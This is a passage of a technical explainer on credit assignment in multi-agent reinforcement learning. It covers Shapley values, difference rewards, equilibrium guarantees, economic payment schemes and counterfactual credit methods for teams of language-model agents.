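The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this by averaging over every order in which the agents could have joined. Let $v(C)$ be the value of $G$ if only the agents in group $C$ take part, with $v = 0$ for an empty group. For a team $N$ of $n$ agents, agent $i$'s Shapley value is

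$$\text{Sh}_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is what agent $i$ adds when it joins group $C$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which the members of $C$, and nobody else, join before agent $i$. With two agents, each agent joins first in one order and second in the other, so the fraction is ½ in both cases.

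| Task | Agent 1 adds if it joins first | Agent 1 adds if it joins second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both necessary | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Additive | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Agent 2's values are the same, so the two shares add up to 1 in every task. For any team, the shares add up to the final $G$, because the agents' additions add up to it in each order. An agent that never adds anything gets 0, and agents that contribute equally get equal shares.

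The shares differ when the agents have different roles. Suppose three agents must open a vault. Agent 1 has the only key, and either agent 2 or agent 3 can pull the door open. The difference rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Of the six orders in which the agents can join, agent 1 completes the job in the four where it doesn't join first. Agents 2 and 3 each complete it in one of the other two. The Shapley values are therefore ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙, so agents 2 and 3 each get some credit even though the job needs only one of them.

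This makes the Shapley value attractive for explaining a result or dividing a prize, and researchers have also used it to credit language models that work in a team. But adding up to $G$ doesn't make a reward good for learning. Equal shares of the team reward also add up to $G$, and they leave all of the noise in. In the three two-agent tasks, an equal split gives the same rewards as the Shapley value when both agents work. The two differ when one agent is idle. If only agent 2 does the redundant job, agent 1 gets half a point from an equal split but has a Shapley value of 0.

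A more serious problem is that the Shapley value need not be factored. Suppose again that each agent working on the redundant task uses fuel that lowers $G$ by 0.3. When both work, agent 1 would add 0.7 if it joined first and −0.3 if it joined second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. If it stayed idle, its Shapley value would be 0. Agent 1 is therefore rewarded more for working, although stopping would raise $G$ from 0.4 to 0.7. The error arises because the Shapley value gives agent 1 credit for what it would have added without agent 2, even though agent 2 was there.

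Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Shapley Q-value*, defend the Shapley value with a theory about which groups would choose to stay together. A division of the reward is in the "core" if no group of agents could earn more by leaving and working on its own. They argue that the Shapley value is in the core, and that this guarantees the best possible result for the whole team. The argument assumes that separate groups never lose by merging:

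$$v(C \cup D) \ge v(C) + v(D)$$

The redundant task violates this condition, because each agent could earn 1 alone but together they also earn only 1. Even when the condition holds, a stable division may not exist. If any two of three agents can do a job worth 1, each pair must receive at least 1 in total, or it would do better by leaving. This requires 1.5 across the three agents, but there is only 1 to share. The usual definition of a convex game, the type of game the theory relies on, is stricter and rules this case out. A learning agent also faces a different problem from the one the theory covers. Artificial agents usually can't leave the team, and a stable division doesn't imply that an action with a higher Shapley value leads to a higher $G$.

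Calculating the Shapley value can also take too many evaluations of $G$. A team of $n$ agents has $2^n$ possible groups, including the empty one. With 20 agents, that is 1,048,576 groups, while difference rewards for the whole team need only 21 evaluations. A designer can reduce the number of evaluations by averaging over a random sample of the orders in which agents join, but this adds sampling noise to the estimate.

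Wang and colleagues estimate the values with a neural network. Their Shapley Q-value replaces $v(C)$ with a group's expected future reward, so it works on tasks with many steps. Learning separate values for the group with and without the agent was difficult and unstable, so the network estimates the difference between them directly. They tested the method on three simulated tasks, in which agents navigate together, chase prey or cross a road junction. It learned significantly faster than several other methods, including COMA.

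A network still needs data that distinguishes one task from another. If both agents have worked in every round so far, $G$ has always been 1, which fits the redundant, necessary and additive tasks equally well. Exploration produces some rounds in which one agent does something else, but in a large team most possible groups will never have acted on their own, so the network has to estimate their values from data on other groups. Learned counterfactuals such as COMA's critic have the same problem, but the Shapley value requires estimates for many more situations that never occurred.

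### When one agent changes what another does

Agents can also affect $G$ by influencing their teammates. Suppose $G$ is the value of the site where a follower ends up. Without guidance, the follower goes to a site worth 2. A leader can guide it to a site worth 5 or to one worth 1, but the leader's own position has no effect on $G$.

If the designer removes the leader but keeps the follower where it actually went, $G$ doesn't change, and the leader's difference reward is always 0. This is the same failure as in the gate example. The designer could instead work out what the follower would have done without the leader. The follower would have gone to the site worth 2, so the leader's reward is $G - 2$.

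| Leader's choice | G | Reward with the follower's move held fixed | Reward if the follower can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide it to the good site | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Leave it alone | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guide it to the bad site | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The last column ranks the choices correctly. If the agents act at the same moment and can't see each other, the two calculations give the same result, because the follower has nothing to respond to.

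Letting the follower respond requires a simulator or a good model of its behaviour. Gonzalez, Viswanathan and Tumer (2024), in *Indirect Credit Assignment in a Multiagent System*, proposed a simpler method called D-Indirect. The designer removes the agent together with every teammate it influenced, and doesn't rerun anything:

$$D^{\text{indirect}}_i = G(\text{everyone}) - G(\text{everyone except } F_i)$$

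The set $F_i$ contains agent $i$ and the teammates it influenced. This resembles Wolpert and Tumer's clamping of an effect set, except that the designer uses what happened to judge which agents belong in the set.

Gonzalez and colleagues tested D-Indirect with ten simulated shepherds, each starting next to one sheep. The sheep followed fixed flocking rules and didn't learn. Ten points of interest lay scattered over the map, and $G$ depended only on how close the nearest sheep was to each point after 200 steps:

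$$G = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{1}{\text{distance from point } j \text{ to the nearest sheep}}$$

A shepherd's set $F_i$ included the sheep that had stayed closest to it. Suppose one of these sheep ends up 2 units from a point and the next nearest sheep is 20 units away. Removing the first sheep lowers that point's contribution to $G$ from 0.05 to 0.005, so the shepherd receives 0.045 for guiding it there. An ordinary difference reward gives the shepherd nothing, because it removes only the shepherd, whose position isn't in the formula for $G$.

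An evolutionary method improved a population of 50 neural networks for each shepherd, in 20 independent trials of 500 generations per reward. Shepherds with the ordinary difference reward learned nothing, since their reward was 0 whatever they did. Shepherds with the team reward learned, and those with D-Indirect learned much faster and reached a higher $G$. This is an unusual case in which the team reward clearly beats a difference reward. Here, a difference reward worked only when its counterfactual included an agent's indirect effects.

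D-Indirect can still reward the wrong action if the leader's choice determines who is in $F_i$. In the example with one follower, the leader counts as influencing the follower only when it guides it. If it guides the follower to the bad site, the designer removes both agents and the leader receives 1 − 0 = 1. If it leaves the follower alone, the designer removes only the leader, who receives 2 − 2 = 0. The leader therefore learns to prefer the bad site to doing nothing, although this lowers $G$. Removing the follower in all three cases would solve the problem, because the leader would then receive 5 for the good site, 2 for leaving the follower alone and 1 for the bad site. The shepherding test was probably less vulnerable, since the sheep started away from the points and an unguided sheep was unlikely to help much.

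In *Influence Based Reward Shaping Without A Heuristic*, Gonzalez, Iyer and Tumer (2025) offer a proof that D-Indirect is aligned with $G$, but the proof assumes that agent $i$ cannot affect the subtracted term. This assumption holds if $F_i$ is a fixed set that includes every agent $i$ could influence, but not if the set changes with $i$'s action. Gonzalez et al. also say that designers don't normally rerun the other agents' behaviour because doing so would break the guarantee of alignment. That is true of some reruns, such as one that starts partway through a task from a situation agent $i$ has already changed. But a rerun from the beginning, with the same policies for the other agents and the same random events, gives a result that doesn't depend on what agent $i$ did, so subtracting it keeps the reward aligned with $G$.

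The main aim of the 2025 work is to find out who influences whom without a rule written for each task. Earlier methods simply counted two agents as influencing each other if they were close together. The proposed measure compares the follower's action probabilities after the leader's real action with their average over all the actions the leader might have taken:

$$c = D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_2 \mid a_1)\;\big\|\;\textstyle\sum_{b} p(b)\,p(a_2 \mid b)\,\big]$$

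Here $a_1$ is the leader's action, $a_2$ is the follower's, and $b$ runs over the leader's possible actions. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the leader goes left or right equally often, and the follower copies it 90% of the time. After the leader goes left, the follower goes left with probability 0.9, compared with 0.5 on average, so $c$ is about 0.37. If the follower ignored the leader, $c$ would be 0. The designer would count the follower as influenced whenever $c$ is above a threshold.

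Gonzalez and colleagues tested the basic idea with a drone and a rover. The rover had to reach a point 10 units from the start but could sense only the drone, and only within 5 units. The drone could sense the point but couldn't capture it. With trained policies, the drone guided the rover to the point in all 50 runs. In 50 more runs with the same points but the drone frozen in place, the rover moved between only four positions near the start. Freezing the drone clearly showed its influence, but the pair had already learned to work together using a reward based on distance. Early in training, the rover would not yet have learned to follow the drone, so there would be little influence to measure.

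Followers that already know how to follow avoid this difficulty and can also help with tightly coupled tasks. Gonzalez, Festa and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Credit Assignment for Multiagent Leader-Based Learning*, gave each learning leader a group of followers with simple pre-programmed behaviour. A leader that goes to the right place brings some of the required partners with it. These teams learned much faster and more reliably than teams that used comparable credit methods without followers. Some of the improvement probably came from the followers themselves, because fewer agents had to discover the right action at the same time.

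## Do agents that follow difference rewards reach the best joint result?

Agents that follow difference rewards don't always reach the best joint result. A team with factored rewards can settle on a joint action that no agent can improve alone, although several agents could improve it by changing their actions at the same time, as with the two agents who have to lift a box together.

Suppose two rovers have to meet to exchange samples, and each picks a place without knowing the other's choice. Meeting at the crater is worth 10 points, meeting at the ridge is worth 6, and missing each other is worth nothing. The table gives rover 1's difference reward for both possible defaults.

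| Rover 1 | Rover 2 | G | Difference reward, default "ridge" | Difference reward, default "crater" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crater | Crater | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ridge | Crater | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Crater | Ridge | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Ridge | Ridge | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If both rovers have settled on the ridge, rover 1 loses 6 points by going to the crater alone, whichever default the designer chose. The same is true of rover 2, so both stay at the ridge. Every other difference utility has the same 6-point gap, so neither rover would leave alone under any of them.

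Ordinary exploration is unlikely to get the rovers to the crater either. The crater is the better choice for rover 1 only if rover 2 goes there in more than three eighths of rounds. If rover 2 prefers the ridge and picks a place at random in 10% of rounds, it visits the crater in only 5%. Rover 1 then averages 0.5 points of $G$ at the crater and 5.7 at the ridge. Rover 2 would have to pick at random in more than three quarters of rounds to make the crater the better choice for rover 1.

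### Potential games

Game theorists call a game an exact potential game if a single function, $\Phi$, tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its action, its reward changes by the same amount as $\Phi$:

$$U_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - U_i(a_i, a_{-i}) = \Phi(a_i', a_{-i}) - \Phi(a_i, a_{-i})$$

Every difference utility meets this condition with $\Phi = G$, because the subtracted term cancels.

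Agents who improve one at a time therefore always reach an equilibrium. If the agents take turns and each changes its action only when this raises its reward, every change also raises $G$, so the team can never return to an earlier joint action. The number of joint actions is finite, so the changes must stop, and they stop only when no agent can improve alone. This argument works for any factored reward.

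Agents can take a long time to reach an equilibrium. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, note that finding one is computationally hard in general, even in congestion games. But in the second part of the same work, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) simulated 100 network nodes that took turns choosing which of 1,000 data items to store, with room for five each, and the nodes reached an equilibrium within 11 rounds of turns in all 100,000 random layouts. The simulations used two reward rules other than difference rewards, but those rules also create potential games.

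The argument fails when all agents change at once. Suppose rover 1 is at the crater and rover 2 is at the ridge. Each sees where the other went and goes there next time, so they swap places. If they keep doing this, they never meet, although either move alone would have raised $G$.

Some randomness fixes this. If each rover has a 50% chance of reconsidering its choice each round, exactly one of them moves in half of the rounds, so they meet after two rounds on average. But they are equally likely to meet at the ridge or the crater, and they stay where they meet.

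### Which equilibrium do learners reach?

A difference reward doesn't change which joint actions are equilibria, but it could still change which one the agents reach. Colby and Tumer (2015), in *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*, studied this in a model of two evolving agents. Each agent picks action $i$ with probability $x_i$. After each step, the probability changes according to

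$$x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i\,u_i}{\sum_k x_k\,u_k}$$

where $u_i$ is the action's fitness, its average reward given the other agent's current probabilities. Actions with above-average fitness become more common, and the rest become rarer.

Colby and Tumer compute the difference reward by subtracting from $G$ its average over the agent's own actions, then add the largest value of $G$ to keep every fitness positive. They prove that if the best action currently has below-average fitness, the difference reward gives it a higher probability after the next step than $G$ does.

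In their model, however, switching from $G$ to the difference reward only adds the same positive number to the fitness of each of the agent's actions. This shrinks the relative differences between the actions' fitnesses, so every probability changes more slowly. The table shows the effect on the two rovers if both start with the same probability of going to the crater.

| Probability of crater now | After one step with G | After one step with the difference reward |
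|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the difference reward slows the decline of the better choice, as the theorem requires, but the rovers still end up at the ridge. In the second row, it slows their progress towards the crater. Adding a constant to $G$ would have the same effects. If the two agents start with different probabilities, the added numbers differ between them, which can slightly change which starting points lead to each equilibrium.

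Colby and Tumer report that tests from many starting points supported their theory. The model uses exact average rewards, so it leaves out attribution noise, the main thing a difference reward removes. It therefore provides little evidence about how quickly real learners reach an equilibrium.

The best equilibrium is hardest to find when a failed attempt at it greatly lowers $G$. Suppose the rovers can also meet at their base for 5 points, and a rover that goes to the crater alone gets stuck, which lowers $G$ to −20. If rover 2 picks among the three places at random, rover 1 averages −10 at the crater, about −4.7 at the ridge and −5 at the base. Rover 1 learns to avoid the crater, even though the best joint action is for both rovers to go there.

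One remedy is to evaluate each agent alongside good partners. Colby and Tumer (2012) kept a "hall of fame" that approximated each agent's best possible partners, and used it to bias an evolutionary search. In the rover example, a rover tested with a partner that goes to the crater would score 10 there. Difference rewards alone improved performance by up to 50%, and adding the bias increased the improvement to as much as 75%. The team still has to discover good partners before it can record them.

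Another remedy is to accept some changes that lower $G$. Simulated annealing, a standard search method, does this often at first and less often as it runs. Wolpert and Tumer report that combining such a method with their rewards outperformed simulated annealing alone by more than two orders of magnitude. That comparison measures how much the rewards improve the search, but it doesn't show how often the search gets agents out of a poor equilibrium.

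### A guarantee of half the best result

In general, an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint result. If the crater were worth 1,000 points, the rovers could still get stuck at the ridge with 6. But in one important class of problems, every equilibrium achieves at least half the best possible $G$. Game theorists call the ratio between the worst equilibrium's $G$ and the best possible $G$ the price of anarchy.

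Adrian Vetta proved the result in 2002. Liu, Chong and Pezeshki (2016), in *Performance Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Submodular Utility Systems with User Groups*, restate his conditions:

- $G$ never falls when agents do more.
- $G$ has diminishing returns, so an action adds less when other agents are already doing more. Mathematicians call such a function submodular.
- Each agent's reward is at least as large as the amount $G$ would lose if the agent dropped out.
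- The agents' rewards add up to no more than $G$.

If the task meets the first two conditions and $G$ is zero when no agent takes part, the difference reward with "absent" as the default meets the other two. It meets the third exactly because it equals the loss in $G$ when the agent drops out. It meets the fourth because it rewards each agent as if that agent had joined last, when its contribution is smallest.

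The proof for difference rewards is short. Let $a$ be an equilibrium and $o$ the best joint action, and let $G(a_{-i})$ be the result without agent $i$. Then

$$G(o) \le G(a) + \sum_i \big[G(o_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_{-i})\big] \le G(a) + \sum_i \big[G(a) - G(a_{-i})\big] \le 2\,G(a)$$

The first step holds because adding all the actions in $o$ to those in $a$ gives a result of at least $G(o)$, and by diminishing returns, each added action $o_i$ contributes no more than it would if agent $i$ took it instead of $a_i$. The second step holds because no agent can raise $G$ by switching from $a_i$ to $o_i$. The third holds because the difference rewards add up to no more than $G(a)$.

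A team's result can fall close to half of the best possible, as in a small covering problem where $G$ is the total value of the sites that at least one agent visits. A lake is worth 10 points, a ridge 9 and a dune 1. Rover 1 can reach the lake or the ridge, and rover 2 can reach the lake or the dune.

| Rover 1 | Rover 2 | G | Rover 1's difference reward | Rover 2's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
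| Lake | Lake | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lake | Dune | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Ridge | Lake | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Ridge | Dune | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The best result is 19, but the second row is also an equilibrium, and there the team earns 11, or 58% of the best result. Rover 1 would lose a point by moving to the ridge, and rover 2 would lose a point by moving to the lake. If the ridge were worth almost 10 and the dune almost nothing, the share would fall to nearly half, so no guarantee above half can hold for all such problems.

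A team reward has the same equilibria as the difference reward, so it has the same guarantee, even though the agents' rewards add up to more than $G$. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the difference reward's lower noise. In *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) put the team reward's guarantee at one half in covering problems.

Vetta also proved a stronger bound, $1/(1+c)$, where the curvature $c$ measures how much of an action's value other agents' actions can remove. If actions never overlap, $c$ is 0 and every equilibrium is optimal. If others can make an action worthless, $c$ is 1 and the guarantee is one half. Liu and colleagues extended this to agents that form groups and choose their actions jointly within each group, and proved a tighter bound for them. If the two rovers formed a group, they would choose the result worth 19, but a large group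 has many more joint actions to consider.

The guarantee can also apply when agents learn at the same time. A no-regret algorithm eventually earns an average reward at least as high as the best single action would have earned in hindsight. The swapping rovers don't meet this standard, because either one would have done better by staying in one place. If all agents use no-regret algorithms and the conditions on $G$ hold, the team's average $G$ is eventually at least about half of the best possible, which follows from averaging the proof over the rounds. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden note in *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) that worst-case guarantees for equilibria carry over to many learning rules in this way.

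The rover domain described earlier meets the conditions. Only the best observation of each point counts, so extra observations have diminishing returns and never lower $G$. The bar problem doesn't meet them, because too many visitors lower $G$, so the guarantee doesn't apply. But checking the possible moves in the version with 60 agents and seven nights shows that its only equilibria are the best possible arrangements, which helps explain why difference rewards did so well there.

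Agents can do much worse on tasks with increasing returns. Suppose 20 agents can each work alone at a site worth 1 point, or join a shared site worth $j^2$ points when $j$ agents are there. If they all work alone, $G$ is 20. An agent that moves to the shared site by itself still adds only 1, so it gains nothing by moving, even though $G$ would be 400 if they all moved. For tasks of this kind, Paccagnan and Marden's formula guarantees only 5% of the best joint result with the best reward rule, and about 2.6% with the difference reward.

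### Rewards with better worst cases

A designer can improve the guarantee by using rewards that aren't factored. In covering problems, a difference reward gives an agent the full value of a site if it is alone there, but when two agents are there, neither gets anything. Martin Gairing derived a rule that instead gives two agents about 42% of the site's value each, and three agents about 25% each. This raises the guarantee for large teams from 50% to $1 - 1/e$, about 63%. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, no fast central algorithm can guarantee more for the standard covering problem unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

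With the new rule, the rovers in the last example no longer get stuck. If rover 1 is at the lake and rover 2 is at the dune, rover 2 can earn 4.2 by joining rover 1 and only 1 by staying, so it moves. Rover 1 then earns 4.2 at the lake and could earn 9 at the ridge, so it moves too, and $G$ reaches 19. Rover 2's move lowered $G$ from 11 to 10, so no factored reward would have encouraged it.

Paccagnan and colleagues showed how to find the best rule for a broader class of problems, in which $G$ is a total over separate resources. Let $w(j)$ be the value of a resource with $j$ agents, and let $f(j)$ be the reward each of them receives. Suppose $a$ agents use a resource only in the equilibrium, $b$ use it only in the best joint action, and $x$ use it in both. A computer then searches for the rule $f$ with the smallest $\mu$ that satisfies

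$$w(b+x) + a\,f(a+x) - b\,f(a+x+1) \le \mu\, w(a+x)$$

for every possible combination of $a$, $b$ and $x$. At an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching to its part of the best joint action, so the terms with $f$ add up to at least zero over all the resources. Adding up the inequalities therefore shows that the best $G$ is at most $\mu$ times the equilibrium $G$, which guarantees a share of $1/\mu$.

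For example, if one agent covers a site in the equilibrium and a different agent covers it in the best joint action, then $a = b = 1$ and $x = 0$. With the difference reward, $f(1) = 1$ and $f(2) = 0$, so $\mu$ must be at least 2. Raising $f(2)$ to 0.42 lowers this minimum to 1.58, which gives the 63% guarantee.

Paccagnan and Marden tested the method on a problem in which vehicles choose targets and each vehicle succeeds with probability $p$. For the difference reward, their formula simplifies to a guarantee of $1/(1+p)$, so the worst case is better when vehicles are less reliable, because a second vehicle is then more useful. They created 100,000 random problems with ten vehicles, 11 targets, two options per vehicle and $p = 0.8$, and found the worst equilibrium of each by checking every possibility. "Equal share" divides a target's value equally among the vehicles that choose it.

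| Reward | Guaranteed share of the best result | Lowest share found |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| Equal share | 56.8% | 74.4% |
| Optimized rule | 68.8% | 80.2% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but even the worst results were well above the guarantees.

Under the optimized rules, the best joint action may no longer be an equilibrium. Suppose rover 1 can reach only the lake, worth 10, and rover 2 can choose between the lake and a dune now worth 4. The best result is 14, with one rover at each. Gairing's rule gives rover 2 a reward of 4 at the dune but 4.2 for sharing the lake, so rover 2 leaves the dune for the lake and $G$ falls to 10. A difference reward would give rover 2 nothing at the lake, so it would stay at the dune.

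Ramaswamy and colleagues proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in covering problems if each agent's reward depends only on the value of its site and the number of agents there. A rule that always keeps the best joint action as an equilibrium can guarantee, in its worst equilibrium, no more than half the value of that best action. A rule that guarantees 63% of the best value in its worst equilibrium can guarantee no more than 63% in its best one. A designer who expects the agents to find a good equilibrium should therefore prefer the difference reward, while one who fears a bad equilibrium may prefer the optimized rule.

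They also found a way to avoid the trade-off. If agents receive one more piece of information, roughly the value of the most valuable uncovered site, a rule can guarantee 63% in the worst case and still keep the best joint action as an equilibrium.

### Payments between people

Economists developed payments similar to difference rewards decades earlier. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves described ways to charge people for the effect of their preferences on everyone else. Suppose a town must choose between a library and a park. Ann values the library at 50, while Bob and Cat value the park at 30 and 10. The library wins 50 to 40. Without Ann, the town would have built the park, so the others lose 40 because of her vote, and she pays that amount under Clarke's scheme. Her net gain is 10, which is the total value of the decision minus the total the others could have had without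 her.

Ann has no reason to lie about her preferences. If she claims to value the library at 100, she still pays 40. If she claims to value it at less than 40, the town builds the park and she gains nothing. Groves payments generalize this rule. They leave each person with the total value of the decision minus an amount that doesn't depend on their own report, which is the same form as a difference utility.

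A Clarke payment differs from a difference reward in two main ways. It lets the town choose again without Ann, while a difference reward usually holds the other agents' actions fixed. Also, if the town knows everyone's values and can calculate which option is best, it chooses that option directly, so it can't get stuck at a poor equilibrium. The difficulty is getting people to reveal what they want, a concern that Wolpert and Tumer say comes from designing systems for people, who may have information they don't want to share.

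If Ann's 40 went to Bob and Cat, they could increase it by exaggerating how much they wanted the park. To keep everyone honest, the town may therefore have to take money away from the group.

Holmström's 1982 paper on teams found a similar problem in partnerships. Suppose two partners each choose an effort $e_i$, at a cost of $e_i^2/2$, and their output is $e_1 + e_2$. An extra unit of effort produces one unit of output, so the best effort is 1 each, which gives an output of 2 and a surplus of 1 after costs. If the partners split the output equally, each gets only half of what an extra unit of effort produces, so each chooses an effort of ½ and the surplus falls to 0.75. With ten partners, each chooses an effort of 0.1, and the surplus is 0.95 when it could have been 5.

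Other ways of dividing the output don't solve the problem. When output rises by one unit, the partners' payments can rise by only one unit in total. But each partner will choose the best effort only if they receive the whole unit. Holmström concluded that the partners need an outsider who can take or add money. For example, each partner could receive the whole output minus a fixed fee of 1. When both choose the best effort, each receives 1 and the payments add up to the output. If one partner stops working, output falls to 1, both partners receive nothing and the outsider keeps the 1.

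Holmström's result assumes that the partners can observe only their total output. In this example, they could solve the problem by measuring each partner's contribution and paying that amount as a difference reward, because the contributions add up to the output. Measuring contributions isn't enough when they interact. In the earlier task that needs both agents, each agent's difference reward equals the full output, so a firm would have to pay out twice what it earned. Markets also have budget limits, and Chandan and colleagues study how to set road charges and rebates within them.

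These limits don't apply to artificial agents, because their rewards don't come out of a budget. Paccagnan and colleagues argue that requiring rewards to add up to $G$ makes sense for dividing costs between people but matters little when designing artificial agents. The requirement would also lower the worst-case guarantee. In the class of problems they study, equal share is the only rule whose rewards always add up to $G$, and in large covering problems it guarantees 50% of the best possible $G$, compared with 63% for the optimized rule. The optimized rule also performed better on average in the data-storage simulations.

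## How is credit divided in teams of language-model agents?

A team of language-model agents is a set of calls to a language model that build on one another's text to produce one answer. Each call's prompt describes its role. A planner might outline a solution, a solver might carry it out and a checker might look for mistakes. The roles can use different models or one model with different prompts. At the end, the team receives a single grade $G$, such as 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. Reinforcement learning uses $G$ to make the messages that led to good answers more likely.

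These teams differ from the earlier examples in two ways. First, an agent's action is a whole message, so a designer can't average over every alternative, as COMA does with a soldier's few possible actions, and can only sample some by running the model again. Second, the agents act in order, and each one reads what came before, so a useful counterfactual has to let the later agents respond to the new message. If a designer replaced the planner's message but kept the solver's answer, the grade would never change and every plan would get a reward of zero. The gate example failed for the same reason.

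### Idle and harmful messages

Suppose a solver answers 60% of a certain kind of problem correctly, whatever the planner writes. If both agents receive the grade as their reward, training makes the planner's useless message more likely after 60% of the runs. Current methods weaken this effect by comparing runs on the same problem. For example, the common method group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of runs and subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward. The useless message then receives about 0.4 after a correct answer and −0.6 after a wrong one, which averages to zero. Training therefore doesn't improve the planner, but the random credit still changes its policy.

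A harmful message can also receive positive credit. If it lowers the solver's success rate to 50%, compared with 60% for the planner's usual messages, it receives about 0.4 in half of the runs. Its average credit is about −0.1, so a shared reward would eventually discourage it, but only after many runs. This is attribution noise again, caused here by chance variation in the solver's success instead of another agent's exploration.

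Some messages in real teams contribute little. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, which introduced the CCPO training method, studied teams in which a "Thinker" writes reasoning and a "Solver" then answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the Solver in some pairings did better alone than with the Thinker's help. Even after training with CCPO, removing the Thinker lowered accuracy by only 1.4 and 1.6 points for two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and by 4.6 points for a smaller one.

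Harmful agents seem to be less common than idle ones. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) reports that training planners and workers with a method called SHARP reduced the share of harmful workers from 5.48% to 4.40%.

### Replaying a run from one message

The most direct way to find out what a message was worth is to go back and try another. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, do this with a method called C3, short for "credit assignment by counterfactual continuation":

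1. Run the team once and record everything the agents read and write.
2. Return to the point just before one message. Keep all the earlier messages, and ask the same agent for several alternatives.
3. For each alternative, let the rest of the team finish the task, more than once if the budget allows, and grade every answer.
4. Average the grades for each alternative, then subtract the average for the other alternatives.

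With $n$ alternatives that each get the same number of runs, the credit for alternative $j$ is

$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j} \hat Q_k$$

where $\hat Q_j$ is its average grade. Suppose a planner writes four plans for the same problem, and the solver tries each one four times.

| Plan | Correct answers | Average grade | Average of the other plans | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
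| A | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.42 | +0.33 |
| C | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.33 |
| D | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

Training then makes plans A and B more likely and plans C and D less likely. The subtracted average estimates the team's expected grade if the planner wrote a new plan in its usual way. C3's credit is therefore a sampled version of the aristocrat utility, except that the later agents respond to each alternative.

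Chen and colleagues call this credit "exact", meaning that it is right on average and doesn't rely on a learned model of the reward. This holds only if the record contains everything that could affect the rest of the run, a condition they express as "the trace is the state". In their tests, the record is complete because a fixed template builds each agent's prompt from the problem and earlier messages.

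Other systems may need more care. If an agent has a private memory, the designer must save and restore it before the rerun. If a search tool returns random results, the rerun can draw new ones, which adds noise but no bias. The guarantee fails when something hidden has changed. For example, if an agent books the last seat on a flight, restoring the conversation text doesn't restore the seat, so every alternative that tries to book it will fail. Chen and colleagues advise treating a system as having hidden state unless the designer can show otherwise.

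### How many reruns does a message need?

Credit that is right on average can still be very noisy. Let $B$ be the number of graded runs at one decision point, divided equally among $n$ alternatives, so that each gets $c = B/n$. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the grade when the message stays the same. An alternative's own average has variance $\sigma^2/c$, and the average for the other $n-1$ has variance $\sigma^2/((n-1)c)$. Adding the two gives

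$$\text{Var}(\hat A_j) = \frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}$$

Four alternatives with 16 runs give a variance of $\sigma^2/3$. If each message leads to a correct answer half the time, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25 and the standard error of the credit is about 0.29. In the example above, the gap between plans B and C is less than two standard errors, so the two plans could be equally good.

For a fixed $B$, the variance is lowest, at $4\sigma^2/B$, when there are only two alternatives. But then the agent makes only one comparison, so the designer has to choose between trying more messages and measuring each one more accurately. Chen and colleagues tested the formula on six workflows with 2 to 10 decision points and found that the observed variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted variance.

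The formula doesn't contain the number of agents. Earlier agents add no noise because their messages stay fixed. The noise from later agents is included in $\sigma^2$, which cannot exceed 0.25 when the grade is 0 or 1. If $G$ were instead a sum of contributions from all the later agents, $\sigma^2$ would grow with their number, and so would the noise in C3's credit.

Longer workflows also require more computation. If a team is limited to eight runs per problem, five decision points leave fewer than two alternatives at each, too few for C3 to compare. Giving every point four alternatives with four continuations each avoids this but requires much more text. A chain of two agents then needs 24 new messages per problem, and a chain of ten needs 760, because a rerun from an early point must regenerate all the later messages.

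Chen and colleagues also checked whether the credit was consistent by splitting each alternative's four continuations into two pairs and using each pair to rank the alternatives. In the table, a reliability of 1 means the two rankings always agreed, and 0 means they were unrelated. "Signal" is the variance of the alternatives' true values, and "noise" is the variance of an average over four continuations.

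| Workflow | Decision points | Reliability | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Three-agent chain | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Two agents alternating twice | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Five-agent chain | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Ten-agent chain | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

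All these measurements are for the first message in the workflow, and they are less reliable in longer chains mainly because that message has less effect on the result. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, so one version is about as good as another. Later agents can probably also correct a poor start. A designer would need roughly 100 continuations per message to rank the ten-agent chain's first messages as reliably as two continuations rank those of the two-agent chain. Those runs would be better used on messages that affect the result.

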